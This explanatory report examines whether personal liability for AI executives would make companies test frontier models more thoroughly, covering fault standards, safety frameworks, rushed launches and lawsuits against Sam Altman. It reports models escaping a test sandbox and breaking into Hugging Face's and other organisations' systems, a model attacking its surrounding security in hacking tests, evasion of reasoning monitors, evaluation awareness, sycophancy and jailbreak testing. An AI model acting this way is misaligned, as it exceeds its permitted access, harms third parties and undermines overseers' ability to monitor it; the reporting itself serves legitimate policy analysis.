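# Would personal liability for executives make AI companies test their models more seriously before release?

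## What does it mean to make an AI executive personally liable?

Personal liability is a legal penalty or debt that falls on an individual, not only on their employer. Some lawmakers, campaigners and investors want to apply it to the people who run AI companies. They argue that a chief executive who could lose savings, a career or freedom over a careless release would make sure the company tested its models properly first. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

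Suppose the chief executive of an AI company can beat a rival to market by releasing a new model on Monday. Her head of safety wants two more months, because an early test suggested that the model can help with cyberattacks and nobody has finished checking the safeguards. She releases it on Monday anyway. If someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue the company, and a regulator may fine it. The company normally pays in such cases. Personal liability concerns what a court or regulator can do to the executive herself.

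### Why the company normally pays

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and run it. It signs the contracts, owns the model and owes the debts. Its shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested, but the company's creditors cannot take their personal assets. In the 1890s the House of Lords applied this rule even to Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker who had turned his business into a company and kept 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. When the company failed, he did not have to pay its debts. Courts hold owners liable for a company's debts only in exceptional cases, typically where the company was a sham.

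Limited liability protects people as investors, but not from liability for wrongs they commit themselves. A delivery driver who runs over a pedestrian has committed a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, even if the driver was working for an employer at the time. The pedestrian usually sues the delivery firm, because it has more money and is also liable under vicarious liability, the rule that an employer answers for torts its staff commit in their work. Legal scholars use the term enterprise liability for the broader idea that a business should bear the losses its activities cause.

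So the chief executive has no general immunity. People are liable for the torts they *personally* commit, but it is often unclear what an executive has personally done, and this protects her. Unlike the driver, who was at the wheel, she approved the release date but did not write the code, run the tests or type the request that brought down the hospital. American courts generally hold officers liable for torts they took part in, but require proof of what they did. Protection can be wider elsewhere. In 1991, New Zealand's Court of Appeal heard a case about a one-man advisory firm whose owner had given raspberry growers negligent advice. The judges treated the owner's acts as the company's and did not hold him personally liable.

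### Damages, prosecution and bans

An AI executive could face three kinds of personal liability. Civil damages are money she would owe the people harmed, who must bring the case themselves; plaintiffs have already sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as well as his company. Criminal penalties, meaning fines or prison, require a prosecutor willing to charge her and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regulatory sanctions come from an agency, which might fine her or ban her from holding office in the industry, usually on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. Someone else can pay a damages award for her, but she would have to serve a prison sentence or an industry ban herself.

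Campaigners differ on which of these they want. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, argues that both the companies and their managers should face the risk of huge fines, prosecution and jail. He prefers this to a new regulator partly because he does not trust the Trump administration's appointees to run one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would make the company that develops a frontier model, rather than its executives, pay for the harm the model causes. The bill would be enforced through private lawsuits, class actions and civil penalties.

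### How much fault someone has to prove

A law on personal liability also needs a fault standard, which defines what an accuser must prove about the executive's state of mind or level of care. The table lists these standards from hardest to easiest to prove.

| Fault standard | What the accuser must prove | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She wanted the result | She releases a model so that a client can break into a rival's network |
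| Knowledge | She was practically certain that the result would follow | She reads test results showing that the model gives working attack code to criminals, and releases it unchanged |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She hears that the safeguards often fail, and cancels the retest to keep the launch date |
| Negligence | She missed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | She never asks whether anyone tested the safeguards |
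| Strict liability | Nothing about her state of mind or care | She orders every test anyone knows of, and the model does harm anyway |

The order of the first four follows *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court decision on violent crime. The wording for the top three comes from the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes. Strict liability is rarer in criminal law, but the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, an overview of federal crimes, describes a class of "public welfare" offences that may require no guilty state of mind.

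The standard of fault matters at least as much as the penalty. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls for personal consequences when executives knowingly put the public at risk. That standard would cover an executive who had read bad test results, but it would be much harder to use against one who never ordered the test, even though a law about testing most needs to reach the second executive.

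Negligence would cover her, at least in principle, and it is probably the standard American civil law applies to AI companies now. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. But carelessness means falling short of what reasonable people do, and the industry is still working out what reasonable testing is. A jury would have little to help it decide whether a careful company would have taken the two months. Calo still expects negligence suits to push companies towards stronger testing, much as they have in computer security.

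Under strict liability, the jury would not have to decide that question, which is one reason the idea has gained ground. Kahn (2026) points out in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that it might also fail to work, curtail open-source development and push AI companies into competing with their own customers. Those concerns are about strict liability for companies. A simpler concern about applying it to individuals is that someone could be punished after doing everything right.

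### Waiting for harm, or punishing the skipped test

A law must also specify what triggers liability, whatever fault standard it uses. Harm-based liability arises only if someone is hurt or something is damaged, while conduct-based liability arises when someone breaches a duty, for example by skipping a required test, even if no harm follows.

In the Monday release example, a harm-based rule would make the chief executive liable only if the hospital suffered the attack, traced it to the model, and showed that two more months of testing would have prevented it. Under a conduct-based rule, she would break the law as soon as the company released the model untested, and an inspector could act the next day.

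Driving drunk is an offence even if the driver gets home safely, and killing someone on the way is a separate, more serious offence. Baker's comparison of AI executives with drunk drivers therefore suggests conduct-based liability. However, he describes the existing laws he wants prosecutors to use as laws about the damage AI causes.

Harm-based rules can still affect testing. The Future of Life Institute argues that under its bill, developers who expect to pay for injuries have a reason to make models safe before release. But this incentive is weak if executives doubt that harm will occur or that anyone will prove the connection. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that many AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and testing procedures for outsiders to establish liability properly. And after a catastrophe, a lawsuit would do little to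 help anyone.

Conduct-based rules avoid the wait, but legislators have to specify which tests to run, on which models and to what standard, in a field where the tests change every few months. The two distinctions are also independent. A law could punish an executive for recklessly skipping a test even if skipping it turned out not to matter, or make her pay for harm from a model that her company had tested for a year, even if she was not at fault.

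### What the testing consists of

Pre-release testing covers the evaluations, adversarial testing and safeguard checks that a company runs on a model before making it available. Each big developer publishes a safety framework that sets out which tests it runs, which results require safeguards, and who approves a release. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy.

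Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested how well it could attack software. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During this test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it found a way to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in its framework, and that it needed stronger safeguards.

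Testing AI models also carries risks. In an earlier OpenAI evaluation, AI agents broke into an outside party's systems in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. A liability rule that applied only when a model is released would not cover that break-in.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking a model to see whether it misbehaves. People and automated systems try to jailbreak it, or persuade it to ignore its restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also give models opportunities to break the rules. In very hard hacking exercises where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

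Safeguard checks test the protections around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and whether the model still refuses when the filters are off. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked an early version of Astra's successor to help evade the screening that stops people from ordering dangerous DNA. With the filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. The early version had also refused every time with the full safeguards on, so the public may never have been exposed, but the outside test still changed the product before launch. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the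 model four days later.

Outside evaluators work on the company's terms. METR (2026), which assesses how far AI can carry out AI research, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations it had made on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the November release. A company can also exclude an evaluator. Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, a first for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026).

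At launch the company publishes a system card, a long document that describes the tests and their results. Companies can be candid in these documents. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". In its *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admitted that the model could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to try.

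Interpreting the results often takes judgement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but that its decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are in the end "a function of vibes". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he adds that the decisions are usually good. The data may also be getting harder to trust. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. It is much easier for a legislature to require a test than to require the correct interpretation of an ambiguous result, and it would be harder still to justify imprisoning someone for interpreting it wrongly.

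### What the deterrence argument needs

The case for personal liability rests on three claims, and it needs all of them.

One assumption is that executives control testing. The chief executive in the example does, since she can grant or refuse the two months. But some limits on testing are outside her control. Ordering her staff to invent a reliable test doesn't mean they can, and she cannot prevent a model from detecting that it is being evaluated.

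The case for personal liability also assumes that executives now test too little. Companies sometimes hold back without any new personal threat. OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. This is weak evidence of how companies ordinarily behave, because it is OpenAI's own account and the pause followed an embarrassing failure. Longer testing is also not always better, since it delays defenders from using the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

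The last claim, probably the most doubtful, is that a personal threat would change this more than a threat to the company already does. Faced with prison, the chief executive might take the two months. She might also hand the sign-off to a deputy, or let staff know she would rather not receive warnings in writing.

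## Who decides that a model has been tested enough, and is testing cut short?

OpenAI's chief executive can already delegate the sign-off on a release. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives "all final decisions" on a release to the chief executive or "a person designated by them", including whether to accept the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A prosecutor who wanted to know who had approved a release would start with that provision.

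### Who approves a release, and who can stop one

Before an OpenAI release, staff run automated tests and write up the results. If the model looks dangerous, they also report on the planned safeguards and how well these work. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that can recommend release, deeper testing or stronger safeguards. But the group only advises the company's leadership, which appoints the members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The chief executive in the Monday example would have the authority to release the model even if the group recommended two more months of testing.

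Only the board could then stop her. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee can also delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). These powers are useful only if directors hear about a release in time. Former director Helen Toner testified in 2026 that the board had not known about GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to the complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Tech Justice Law's lawsuit against the company and Altman.

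In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. It makes two companies responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. For release decisions, it refers readers to the older framework. OpenAI promises to record why it considered a model's remaining risk acceptable, but neither document requires the person who accepted the risk to sign that record.

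Anthropic used to identify its decision-makers more precisely. Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force until early 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, in which it assesses whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic and help choose its board. Since April it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). This gives the trust some power over the evidence but not a veto over a release.

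In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, left the approval of its safety plans to internal councils and did not name an executive. A law aimed at "the executive who approves the release" would first have to require Google to choose one.

### The launch of GPT-4o

The best-known accusation of rushed testing concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that staff felt leaders had set the launch date first and squeezed the safety tests to fit. One employee said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Staff completed the tests in about a week. The tests were meant to find out whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon.

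OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but conceded that this was not the best way to work and said the company was rethinking its approach.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who led research with him on controlling future AI systems, left within days and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Lines complaint oversimplifies when it presents these departures as a result of the rushed launch. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, and Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time.

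The plaintiffs in the Lines case and in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* go further than the staff did, alleging that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a single week. If they can prove this, it would be a very clear case of an executive taking part in a decision to test less. The staff's accounts support the claims about the fixed date and the hurried week, but they do not establish that Altman gave the order or that anyone had told him the model was unsafe.

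It may be even harder to show that the missing weeks of testing caused the harm. In both cases, the chatbot allegedly encouraged people in mental health crises to harm themselves, and longer testing for knowledge of biological weapons would not have revealed that problem. Carrier's lawyers also allege that ChatGPT responded appropriately to her daughter throughout 2024 and that the trouble began with later updates. If so, the testing of those updates matters more than the testing before launch.

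In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, its own tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which would have settled the matter. Its leaders trusted these results over the testers and released the update, which the company later called the wrong decision. It would be hard to call this skipped testing, since OpenAI ran the tests it had.

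### Months, then days, then weeks

In the same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with a model that OpenAI was about to release in 2025. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

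This answer has some merit. Under the framework that OpenAI published days later, every covered model goes through automated tests, and slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follows if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Software can run thousands of tests overnight, so a short testing period is not necessarily superficial. But automated tests find only what somebody has thought to look for, so running last year's tests faster may miss a capability that takes experts two months to discover.

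By late 2026, some outside testers, including SecureBio and METR, had weeks rather than days to test models. They tested different companies' models in different ways, so this does not prove that testing has recovered across the industry. Companies also could not simply return to the old timetable, because six months of testing would have delayed GPT-6 Astra's release until well after its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was due.

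Criticism from inside OpenAI has continued. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling its culture "broken" ("OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...", Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was in a good position to judge, but his complaint about the culture is not evidence that OpenAI skipped a particular test.

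### Slowing down without a legal order

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI was late in updating its framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to do so before any model reached the "Critical" level. By August 2026 it thought Astra might already have reached that level, and it was still promising a revision.

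On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and no law required it.

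The six-week training delay may have cost Anthropic little at first, since it had released Mythos 5.2 earlier that month and could keep selling it. Smaller-scale research also continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This suggests that the delay is a modest concession, but it is a poor measure of how seriously the company tests its models, because extra weeks can improve safeguards even if they barely change when a capability arrives.

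The announcement is better evidence that executives control the timetable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Anthropic's own rules also constrain its choices less than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The November pause was therefore Amodei's choice, and a successor under more financial pressure could choose differently.

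### What an executive could fix

Anthropic cites competition as the reason for that rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI similarly allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the rival.

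An executive who delays a release for more testing may fall behind, because she cannot make her competitors slow down. A penalty that applied to executives at all the companies might slow them down, because each would gain less by releasing early. This is a reason to prefer a law to appeals to individual conscience, though the law would work less well against companies in countries that did not enforce it.

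She has more direct control over money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. It also says that stronger security has caused expensive delays to research. Under its framework, the company's leadership is responsible for funding the safety work. The threat of personal liability could plausibly change behaviour here, because an executive who had refused a request for more testing would have to explain what she spent the money on instead.

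Executives also decide how to organise the testing staff, and outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether a change has made testing worse. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological risk and cyberattacks, and OpenAI says they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, objected that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the reported change is not evidence of a smaller testing staff, but it could make it harder to establish what any one executive knew. An executive who feared liability could hire more evaluators, but the supply of experienced ones is limited.

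Penalties cannot make companies run tests that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes. OpenAI treats any one measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It is still working out how to assess the risk that a model will manipulate people, and thinks that monitoring after release may often be more useful than testing beforehand.

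An executive who sees results like these could pay for better research or refuse to release the model. But some tests are missing only because nobody with authority has asked for them, which may be why OpenAI had no sycophancy test. Personal liability is most likely to improve testing in cases like that.

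## What personal liability do AI executives already face?

An executive who never asks for a test is one of the hardest to sue, because American courts decide most such claims under the personal participation rule. The rule makes an officer liable for a tort that she directed, approved or joined in, but not for one that merely happened while she held the title. To hold Sam Altman liable for harm caused by ChatGPT, for example, a plaintiff has to connect him to a particular decision and show that it was careless or worse and led to the harm.

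### Directing the wrong, or joining in

In 1986 the California Supreme Court applied the rule broadly in a case about outdoor lighting. Frances T., who owned a flat in a large housing complex, put up lights after a burglary. The residents' association ordered her to take them down, and an intruder attacked her in the dark. The court let her sue the association's directors personally. It held that directors could be liable if they had authorised or taken part in the wrong, or if they knew or should have known that a hazard under their control could injure her and negligently failed to act.

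The second possibility matters for testing because it covers inaction. The chief executive in the Monday example had heard about the worrying cyberattack result, so she would be exposed to liability. An executive who had heard nothing would have a better defence, because the court also asked what a prudent person would have done knowing only what the director knew.

The rule applies to junior staff too. An engineer who agrees to compress two months of tests into a week has participated more directly than a chief executive who never asked how long the tests took. Plaintiffs rarely sue engineers because engineers cannot pay much, but some have already left themselves the option.

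### The California lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and deliberately bypassed safety protocols. The Raines also sue ten unnamed OpenAI employees, who may include managers and engineers, for allegedly taking part in the shortened testing or overriding advice to delay, and ten unnamed investors for allegedly pressing the company to hurry.

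As in the Lines and Carrier cases, something other than hurried testing may better explain the harm. The Raines also allege that, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with an instruction to stay in them. In February 2025, they say, the company weakened its rules again, and Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. But the Raines attribute these changes to OpenAI, and the early launch to Altman himself. To win against him under the participation rule, they would have to show either that he approved the changed instructions or that proper testing would have exposed the danger.

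OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it was responsible for Adam's death, and said he had misused ChatGPT.

Other families and users have made similar claims. Seven sets of plaintiffs asked for one judge to manage the lawsuits together. They described ChatGPT as a product that OpenAI and Altman had released without reasonable safety testing, and they expected the defendants to raise the same defences in every case. OpenAI and Altman supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted it on February 3 and brought together 12 cases as JCCP 5431.

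The order did not decide whether any claim against Altman was valid. It also suspended challenges to the plaintiffs' complaints until a new judge took over, and these are normally a defendant's first chance to get out of a case. So when the order was issued, no judge in the coordinated cases had ruled on his personal liability. Even if a judge rejected a challenge from Altman, that would establish only that the allegations, if true, were enough in law to support a claim against him.

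Settlements can prevent a ruling. Two of the law firms in the coordinated cases had earlier sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, over a teenager's death, and named its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as individual defendants. The founders and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered what either man had done.

### Florida's case against Altman

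A state has more money and staff than a bereaved family, and less reason to settle quietly. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's founder and chief executive. Nine of its ten counts name him, and the tenth, for fraud, is against OpenAI alone.

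| Claim against Altman | Fault alleged | Failure of testing alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive trade practices (four counts) | He knew or should have known that the practices were unfair or deceptive | Offering ChatGPT without adequate safety tests, and telling the public that the tests were adequate |
| Negligence | He did not take reasonable care | Failing to test ChatGPT's safety adequately |
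| Gross negligence | He consciously disregarded people's lives and safety | Pushing out GPT-4o without enough safety review |
| Strict product liability (two counts) | None needed | Ignoring scientists who recommended safety tests |
| Public nuisance | He knew or should have known that ChatGPT would harm the public | The failures above |

The strict liability counts look weakest against Altman, because strict liability normally applies to businesses that make or sell a product, not to the people who manage them. The other counts depend on what he did.

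Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. It also says that he assured directors at a December 2022 board meeting that a safety panel had approved many GPT-4 features. When the directors asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023, according to the complaint, Altman told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

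These last two allegations are more useful to a plaintiff than the famous one about GPT-4o, because minutes and messages could confirm or refute them and because they concern whether a required review took place. Florida cites no source for its claim that Altman overruled his safety staff. The footnote beside it supports only an employee's remark about the launch party. Florida pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", which means it believes the facts are true but does not claim to know them first-hand.

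Florida tries to show that Altman knew about the danger by quoting his old warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. This is weak evidence, because someone can believe that a future AI could be catastrophic without knowing that GPT-4o would encourage a teenager to hurt himself. The complaint also quotes Altman's 2025 statement that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low", which may become his defence. A jury might accept that as a reasonable approach to a new technology, or might think it meant testing the product on the public.

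Altman, who lives in California, could also object that a Florida court has no power over him. In 1993 the Florida Supreme Court accepted that argument from the president of the company behind 7-Eleven, after a woman sued him over an attack at one of its Florida stores. The court held that what he had done elsewhere, purely as a company officer, did not bring him under Florida's jurisdiction. That protection does not generally cover fraud or other intentional misconduct, which gives Florida a reason to allege more than carelessness. This probably also explains why the state insists that Altman "actively and personally participated".

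The state wants damages, including punitive damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In this law "wilful" includes cases where the defendant should have known better. Florida says that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. The complaint does not specify how much of any award Altman should pay, and it does not seek to imprison him or bar him from running a company.

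The parties spent the first three months of the case disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called the arguments for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). By September 10, a federal judge had sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

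On September 28 Florida asked the court for an order much closer to a rule about testing. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. Anyone who disobeys such an order could be punished for contempt of court, possibly with jail. An order against OpenAI alone would normally bind its officers too, but one that named Altman could still apply to him if he moved to another company. The request is aggressive, and a judge may hesitate to let one state decide how a California company develops its models.

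OpenAI has set out part of its likely defence in other cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's makers are not liable when criminals use factual information it provides. If courts agree, many claims against both Altman and the company would fail, regardless of what he did about testing.

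In October 2026, Texas followed Florida in suing OpenAI and Altman. It sued under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### Criminal law and the Hugging Face break-in

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. The state's Office of Statewide Prosecution opened it after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom the Florida Attorney General identifies as the gunman at Florida State University. To charge Altman as well as the company, prosecutors would need evidence of what he himself knew and did. Evidence that he rushed a launch in 2024 would do little to help them in a case about a shooting the following year.

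The Hugging Face incident raises a different problem, because the AI models did something that would be a crime if a person did it. In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, whose only link to the outside was through third-party software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that they took about 17,000 actions in under two days.

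Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the law does not allow that substitution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

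For that reason, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). He was also unsure that amending the law would help, since such laws are supposed to apply equally to any technology. Lawmakers have nevertheless proposed new rules, including the AI Agent Accountability Act.

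Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI lawyer, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company whose model broke out could plausibly plead ignorance. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Kajunju thinks that after several such incidents, a company that lets another happen has acted at least knowingly.

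He makes a good point about what executives can now be expected to foresee, but it supports a finding of recklessness better than one of knowledge. An executive who has read about earlier break-ins knows that her models might escape, but not that they will or whose computers they would enter. Bailey's objection therefore still holds unless a court reads the statute broadly.

One part of the Act does cover recklessness, applying to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and her colleagues argue that this could apply to a company that switches off a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI meant its models to stay in the sandbox. The precedents Cohen and her colleagues cite involve intentional access.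 Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988, had not meant to cause so much damage, but he did mean the program to enter other people's computers. In a civil case against Porsche, the company had meant to send the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car.

A June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove. Companies may face a more immediate risk from victims, who can sue for damages under the same Act but must also prove a violation.

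The legal uncertainty may still affect how companies behave. Cohen and colleagues advise that before any test with reduced safeguards, companies record the risks, the containment measures and the names of the staff who approved the test. That is more than OpenAI's published frameworks require when someone accepts the remaining risk of a release. Such a record could help an executive show that she had not been reckless, but it could also help prosecutors identify whom to charge. Any charge over a break-in like this would concern how the company ran a test rather than a failure to test.

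### The French investigation of Musk

French prosecutors have gone further with an individual executive. In January 2025 they began investigating the social network X over complaints about its algorithms. They later added allegations about Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which had produced Holocaust denial and sexual images of real people without their consent. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. The suspected offences included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images.

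The prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, who owns X, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews that April. They described the pair as managers of X in law or in fact. Musk had given up the title of chief executive in 2023, but French prosecutors can pursue someone who runs a company in fact even if another person formally holds the job. Musk called the search a political attack, and X denied wrongdoing.

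A summons to a voluntary interview is not a charge, and complicity in French law generally requires that a person knowingly helped to commit the offence. The case is not mainly about testing, but it could become so if investigators found that Musk knew Grok would produce such images and released the feature anyway.

### What directors owe to shareholders

Executives can also face claims from their own companies. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, imposes a duty of oversight on directors and officers. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore those reports. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the duty in safety cases with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream.

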